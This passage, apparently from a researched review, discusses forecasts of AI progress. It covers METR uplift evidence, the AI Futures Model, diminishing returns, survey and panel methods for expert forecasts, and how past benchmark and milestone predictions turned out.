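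A survey METR (2026) published in May produced lower numbers. The median respondent reported that AI tools had tripled their speed, but the median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. On one question worded the same way for each date, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

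Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models and found that an eightfold increase in code implies a researcher uplift of more than 2 in all of them. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

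The best reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them is METR's 2025 trial with experienced open-source programmers. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The data came from February to June 2025, before today's coding agents, so the trial is poor evidence of how much AI speeds up programmers in December 2026. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up.

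METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but no longer trusts the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

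Some programmers refuse to give up AI for a trial, which probably makes the measured uplift too low. Suppose half of all programmers work three times as fast with AI and the other half 1.2 times as fast. If everyone in the first group refuses, the trial measures an uplift of 1.2. Randomized trials are normally better evidence than surveys, but they become harder to run as the tools become more useful.

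METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Overall, the evidence supports an uplift well above 1 at the leading companies, but it can't distinguish an uplift of 3 from one of 10. By Cotra's formula, with compute supplying 40% of normal progress, an uplift of 3 would speed up total progress by a factor of 1.4, and an uplift of 10 by a factor of 2.3.

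### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses a computer model to turn this feedback into dates. Each run of the model simulates one possible future, and the range of results over many runs gives a probability for every date. A run works roughly like this:

1. The forecasters decide what time horizon, coding uplift or revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder, and estimate how much effective compute a model needs to reach it.
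2. Training compute and software improve month by month, which raises effective compute.
3. As effective compute approaches the requirement, AI does more of the coding. The company can then run experiments faster, but only as far as its chips allow.
4. AI also gets better at research judgement, which the forecasters call research taste. This is the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results. With coding automated, it becomes the main thing that people still contribute.
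5. Faster experiments and better judgement speed up software progress, which feeds back into step 2. Improvements become harder to find along the way.

When AI speeds up AI research, the forecast date can move earlier. Suppose coding uplift is now 3, doubles with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and must reach 24 for an Automated Coder. Uplift must then double three times, which requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves tenfold, AI meets the requirement in September 2028, as in the earlier compute example. If AI doubles the pace of software progress, software improves a hundredfold a year, and the date moves to January 2028. Further speed-ups before then would make it earlier still.

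The model replaced *AI 2027*'s *Timelines Forecast*, which estimated when AI would do the coding side of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. One of its methods extended METR's time horizons. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique that objected, among other things, to a version of this method in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whether it starts at an hour or a second, so the forecast barely depends on how capable AI is at the start.

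The forecasters accepted several of titotal's other points and paid a $500 reward for finding the errors. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media didn't represent their model's typical results, and that their forecast for a set of AI research tasks was inconsistent with their forecast for time horizons. They also dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, but still thought such growth was possible.

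Their forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. A major reason was that it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Over the next three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. AI Futures Project attributed these changes partly to METR's revised time-horizon test and partly to results from new models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

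By August 2026 Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, put the odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. In November, after METR's assessment, all the forecasters expected it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its normal rate. (If AI caused 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, so the cautious assumption Lifland and colleagues adopted in December 2025 now looks like a mistake.

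Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
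| Use a simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method gives the later date when the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its inputs. The fourth method gives July 2027 if AI did almost no useful research until a year ago, and December 2027 if the staff's reports of earlier uplift are accurate. Davidson's model applies only if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

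The dates from these methods agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Each method depends on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures, or both, so a mistake about one company could shift most of the dates together. If most of Anthropic's acceleration came from a late benefit of reasoning, the starting speed-up would be well below 1.7, and the methods that use that figure would give later dates.

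The last method may also keep runs that match the present for the wrong reasons. The forecasters discard every run that doesn't match METR's estimate, which would leave fewer than 4% of the runs from Kokotajlo's August version. This is reasonable if the model's structure is right and only its inputs are uncertain, but an observation this unexpected may mean that the structure is wrong. If the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date becomes later, because the surviving runs grow more slowly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

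Research judgement is the hardest part of the model to verify. In the median surviving run, AI already matched a typical human researcher's judgement by September 2026. Yet in November the newest models scored near or below chance on *TASTE*, which asks them to choose between AI safety proposals. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the test is small and judging written proposals is a different skill from deciding which training experiment to run. METR's assessment also suggests a lower level of judgement than that run does. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early "signs of life".

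Forecasts made without this model have also put automated research before 2030. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, May 2026) gives at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic but used only public information. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, a stronger milestone, by 2030.

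### Diminishing returns and limits on compute

Progress keeps accelerating only if the AI workforce grows faster than the work needed for each further improvement. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The same chips can then do twice as much AI work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 4.5 months, the third 3.4 and the fourth 2.5. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, though some physical limit would end the process. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third 13.5, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

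Acceleration is harder because research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiment compute count equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling labour on the same chips makes research only 1.4 times as fast. With this small change in the assumptions, the second doubling in the faster example takes 6.4 months instead of 4.5, so progress slows down rather than accelerating.

The research group Forethought examines this limit and the months it can take to train each new generation of models. It concludes that both would slow progress but might not prevent an accelerating feedback loop. Better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. If each doubling of efficiency also halves the computing power an experiment needs, researchers can run twice as many on the same chips, and the second doubling in the example takes 4.5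 months again. This works only if small experiments still show what will help the largest models.

Some algorithmic improvements, such as the Transformer, help more at larger scales. This weakens the case that AI could keep speeding up AI research on a fixed number of chips, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. He also asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

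None of these examples accounts for new chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is roughly quadrupling each year, so research could keep speeding up for some time even if software alone couldn't sustain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the more important findings for forecasts of 2027, but Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

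### From AI research to other domains

A Superhuman AI Researcher would not automatically be a superhuman lawyer or architect. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would cover nearly all mental work, arrives before 2028. Tadepalli, who had initially endorsed METR's findings, objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress often accept that AI will automate research but think other domains will lag because companies can't easily collect the data they need there, a belief that METR's assessment doesn't test.

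The objection is strongest for work that computers can't grade. Much of AI research is fairly easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's results. Faster research could make AI better at mathematics and programming with methods that already work. To make it better at giving legal advice or choosing research projects, researchers would first have to find a cheaper source of feedback than human experts, or a training method that needs much less feedback. Automated researchers might find one quickly, but forecasters can't estimate how long that would take from the speed of progress on checkable tasks.

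Recent results are mixed in domains where work is hard to check. AI's success rate on freelance projects rose about sixfold in nine months, though better models were not the only cause. AI did not get better at choosing between research proposals. If faster AI research also speeds up progress in these domains, scores on both kinds of test should rise more quickly in 2027 than they did in 2026.

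## Asking experts, superforecasters and crowds

Even a forecast built on data needs human judgement, for example to guess how much compute a capability requires. In domains with no clear trend, such as evaluating research proposals, judgement may be all that forecasters have. Surveys and forecasting panels collect judgements from many people and combine them into one probability for each date. The result depends on whom the organizers ask, how they word the question, how they turn each person's few answers into a full probability curve, and how they pool the curves.

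### Whom to ask

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They caution that these people are experts in AI rather than in forecasting. Sarma and colleagues add that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group checked for this kind of bias by gathering demographic details on many nonrespondents, and found that most demographic groups had responded at similar rates. This check can show whether younger researchers replied more often than older ones, for example, but not whether optimists replied more often than others.

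LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveys the same people repeatedly. It began in 2025 with more than 300 invited experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

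The panel may still not reflect the views of people at the leading AI companies, who made up only 20 of its 76 industry members. In interviews with 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

The gap between AI company staff and the public is larger. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Both groups could be right about their own work, since Anthropic's staff do more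 programming than most people, but they can't both be right about the Nobel-level discovery. Staff know more about unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in their company's success, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company.

### Tasks or occupations, dates or probabilities

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others forecast full automation of labour, which requires machines to meet the same standard in every occupation. The table gives the year by which the pooled forecast reached a 50% probability.

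| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for when AI could do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next survey, from 2024, and sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

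In all three surveys, the forecasts for full automation of occupations were more than 60 years later than those for tasks, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but the order of the questions may have contributed. Before respondents forecast full automation of occupations, they gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go, which may have led them to think about the hardest cases. Respondents who forecast the automation of all tasks didn't go through these steps, and they were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

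A second difference in wording has a smaller but still large effect. Half of the respondents received probabilities and supplied dates, such as the year by which they saw a 50% chance, while the other half received dates and supplied probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. For every task, the median respondent who supplied dates saw a 50% chance within 20 years. The median respondent who supplied probabilities gave only 30% for the next 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

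The same effect appeared for a single job, retail sales. Respondents who supplied probabilities gave a median chance of 50% that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Only about 15% of those who supplied dates said the chance would not reach 50% until 2043 or later.

AI Impacts randomly assigned the versions, so the two groups should have held the same views on average. Many respondents therefore probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out when they read the question. AI Impacts deals with this by keeping every version in each survey and combining the answers to the fixed-date and fixed-probability questions. The combined figure depends less on one choice of words, but averaging can't show which version gives better forecasts.

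### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplies only three points, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To estimate the chance for every other date, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its probability density *t* years from now is

*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) · *θ*^*k*)

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter time. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The curve starts at the present and has a long right tail, which suits forecasts of when something will first happen.

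These three example answers are the median answers for every task, and a gamma curve fits them well. With *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9, the curve gives a 10% chance within 4.9 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 53.

Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't in general pass through three points. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years. The fitted curve gave it 99.98%, so it almost removed that person's doubt. The cause was partly the way the researchers measured errors. They minimized the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities, which counts a change from 90% to 99.98% as no worse than a change from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski prefers logarithmic loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily:

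loss = −Σ [*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

where *p* is the respondent's probability, *q* is the fitted one, and the sum covers the three points. Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change made much difference to the pooled forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

### How to pool the curves

Pooling matters more. Suppose three experts forecast when AI will match accountants:

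| Date | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 60% | 10% | 2% | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| by 2040 | 90% | 50% | 5% | 48% | 50% | 44% |
| by 2060 | 99% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 85% |

The mean gives the highest chance for 2030, because one confident expert can pull it up, and the lowest for 2060, because one doubter can pull it down. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outer forecasts are. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, multiplies the three together, takes the cube root and converts back. It is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which is sensible only if the experts can tell such small chances apart. It also fails when somebody answers 0%, because the pooled forecast then becomes 0% whatever the others think. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 0% or 100%.

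Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities doesn't work either, because a few enormous answers distort the mean. When people were asked how long it would take for every occupation to have a 50% chance of being automatable, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70 years.

AI Impacts uses the mean of the probabilities. In the 2023 survey, respondents who supplied probabilities gave a mean chance of 18% that machines could do every task within ten years, and a median of 10%. Using the mean instead of the median therefore nearly doubles the estimated chance of human-level AI by the early 2030s.

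Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results with the median, and also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each:

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 date for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116. The mean probability doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a large minority gave full automation a low probability even in the distant future.

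The combined forecast isn't clearly more accurate than the others. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and giving tasks and occupations equal weight is a compromise between two contradictory answers. The stronger argument for combining the answers is that people otherwise choose one. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the survey, and seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six of those seven gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the later date, for occupations.

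Respondents disagreed widely, which a single forecast year doesn't show. When Adamczewski combined the two questions, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. The much narrower band in the published graphs is a confidence interval for the average, though it is easy to mistake for the spread of opinion. It narrowed in 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more.

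### Forecasts for particular tasks

Forecasts of when AI will match humans at every task or occupation are a poor guide to any one domain, because they depend on the hardest case. If ten independent tasks each had a 90% chance of being within AI's reach by some date, the chance that all ten would be is about 35%.

AI Impacts therefore also asks about 39 specific tasks. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded AI laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Each respondent considered four tasks, so each task received about 250 forecasts. In the 2023 pooled forecast, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, including programming an entire payment website and writing a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a hit artist's own work. Respondents expected AI to take more than ten years to solve a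 Millennium Prize Problem, but it solved one in September 2026.

The predicted dates for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved one year earlier on average. Because more than a year had also passed between the surveys, the expected wait shortened by about two years. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

A third approach produced forecasts for whole domains. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If a respondent said their area had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, the remaining 60% would take another 15 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, or about 2042. This is probably too late, because the calculation assumes steady progress, whereas 60% of respondents reported that progress had been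 faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% that it had been faster in the first half.

### Predicting what a panel will decide

Someone has to decide whether AI has reached a broad milestone, and LEAP leaves this to its panel. For its AGI question, panellists estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This gives the question a definite answer without a test for every occupation. But panellists have to predict how their colleagues will interpret the definition as well as what AI will be able to do. If the panel is slow to accept that AI meets the standard in every occupation, the date will be later than AI's abilities alone would justify.

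The experts' 80% chance of such agreement, and their median year of 2050 if it happens, come from the round of April and May 2026. In that round, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, again if it happens at all. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, so the chance before 2030 must be lower still. (The multiplication is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

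By contrast, the median forecast among 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk was a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. They may have had a less demanding definition in mind, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to attend such a summit.

An earlier LEAP question was easier to misread. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

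These figures are predicted shares of a vote, which can be very different from probabilities. Suppose one panellist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses it, and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but only the second thinks a majority might choose the rapid scenario. The original answers therefore can't show what probability the experts gave to rapid progress. Readers noticed the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report. The blogger titotal, who had criticized the *AI 2027* model, also published a detailed explanation of it.

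### The panel against the time-horizon trend

LEAP's forecasts for software are easier to compare with other evidence because panellists predicted METR's time horizons. They forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the year when a model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The last two columns of the table show the doubling times implied by the median forecasts, assuming the eight-hour milestone arrives in the middle of the stated year.

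| Group | 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Doubling time until end of 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

Experts and superforecasters expected growth in 2026 to be close to METR's long-run trend of doubling every 196 days. All three groups expected progress to slow sharply in the following years. The experts' two medians imply that doubling will take almost five times as long from 2027 on.

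On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching eight hours takes another 1.37 doublings. If 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, that would take about six months at 130 days per doubling (early November 2026) or about nine months at 196 days per doubling (the end of January 2027). Both dates are well before the superforecasters' median and at least about three years before the experts'.

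The panel might have known something that isn't reflected in the trend. Some panellists may have expected investment in AI to collapse. In an earlier round, some had attributed high company valuations and data centre construction to a bubble. Panellists might also have allowed for METR's test having too few long tasks, which could delay measuring an eight-hour horizon even after a model reaches it.

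These reasons don't explain the forecasts very well. A financial crash could slow progress, but that would explain the forecasts only if the experts thought a slowdown more likely than not and expected it to begin almost immediately after 2026. A simpler explanation is that panellists answered the two questions separately and never checked whether their answers were consistent. Many probably also answered before METR published the result for Mythos Preview, which nearly reached the medians for the end of the year.

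The panel had been too cautious about software before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round from late 2025 in which the median expert predicted a best score of 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60%. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The trend is therefore probably a better guide than the panel for eight-hour software tasks. The panel's error is weaker evidence against its AGI forecast, which depends on many kinds of work for which nobody has measured a comparable trend.

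### How quickly forecasts go out of date

LEAP's spring round came before AI settled the most famous problems in mathematics and before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its medians may well be earlier now. The panel keeps the same members, so the Forecasting Research Institute can tell when people change their minds. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8. The averages rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

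Smaller groups can update faster. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 in November. The forecasting site Metaculus keeps its pooled forecast current by letting anyone revise their forecast at any time and giving recent entries more weight. But people choose whether to take part, so a change in the pooled forecast can reflect new evidence or a different set of participants.

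## How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet, but many predictions about AI had earlier deadlines or have already come true. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, but not how much AI would affect economic growth or employment. Some well-known predictions about jobs expected changes much too early.

### How to score a forecast

AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and AI experts had given 8.6%. On the Brier score, which ForecastBench uses to compare AI systems with people and where lower is better, the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts score 0.84.

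The two groups have similar Brier scores, although the experts' probability was almost four times as high as the superforecasters'. A logarithmic score (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) separates them more clearly, at 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts.

A single bad score doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Calibration over many questions is a better test. Events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time, and when someone forecasts a number, such as a benchmark score, the result should be above their median about half the time.

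### Benchmark scores

The table compares forecasts from several groups with what happened. Each forecast is the group's central estimate.

| Forecasters | Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, mid-2021 | MMLU | 57% by June 2022 | 68% |
| Superforecasters, mid-2021 | MATH | 13% by June 2022 | 50% |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
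| AI Digest survey for 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.1 by end of 2025 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | OSWorld | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Cybench | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath | 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
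| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the contest behind the first two rows, which the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran on the forecasting site Hypermind. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests. The forecasters thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress. A year later he made new forecasts for July 2023, which were much more accurate. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

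The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
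| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may be because they expected faster progress from technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

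Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. Pooling the participants' forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. Part of the reason is that many questions were about things that change slowly. Both this result and the progress of AI forecasters support trend extrapolation as a starting point. Alexander notes that people who extended trend lines had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and the best systems matched them on ForecastBench in July 2026.

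But trend lines can mislead when developers change their methods. When MATH came out in January 2021, its creators found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Anyone who extended that relationship to larger models would have underestimated later progress, as the superforecasters did.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The AI Digest, working with the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI, collected predictions from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much sooner than most AI researchers did. Epoch AI found that the group's median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems on which a human expert scores 1. The medians were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on OSWorld,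 which tests simple computer use, by almost the same amount in logits.

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Some forecasters said the tasks looked hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others were predicting what companies would publish rather than what their models could do, and they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

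Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They had chosen to share their names, so colleagues who did worse may be missing from that list. The three did worst on questions where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

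The LEAP experts, who had more moderate expectations, missed by more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives their FrontierMath forecasts, and the best score passed their median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Corrections to the benchmark explain only some of the rise. Todd, who also sits on the panel, had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score passed that level in 2025, before the corrections.

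The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro is limited evidence because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out. The best models had each solved one problem when the survey took place. GPT-5.2 then solved five, a score of 33% with a standard error of about 12 points. Still, the experts had expected 14% a year later, which is about two problems.

### Research milestones

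AI Impacts' surveys allow a longer comparison, because the group asked about the same 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022. Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 looked well calibrated. Six milestones had come earlier than their median forecasts, and six had come later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside their 90% range, because AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

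The researchers surveyed in 2022 did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median forecasts and none came later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being met that soon. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. Their median forecast for beating professional poker players was 2027, but a program had done it in 2019.

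Alexander's explanation is that many respondents gave whatever delay sounded reasonable, such as a few years for an easy task and several decades for a hard one, instead of calculating a date. People who answer this way will say "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022. If the milestone arrives in 2023, the 2016 forecast is off by one year and the 2022 forecast by five, although both used the same method. The data partly fit this account. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the zero years expected from a fixed date and the six expected from a fixed delay.

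For forecasts about particular domains, the order of the milestones matters as much as the dates. Researchers in 2022 predicted this order poorly. The correlation between the order in which they expected AI to master tasks and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054, Todd reports, which was still some 30 years away. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years later, on 8 September 2026, a date given by Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

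Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath to saturate so quickly, and had thought AI might find it much easier to solve hard problems with known answers than to have new insights. Some forecasts on the same question were too early. The AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin, who posts as Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025.

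Cotra made ten predictions in January 2026 and scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). There were two for each of five kinds of task, one with about an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. By 13 August, three of the five likelier predictions had come true or probably had:

- AI finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might.
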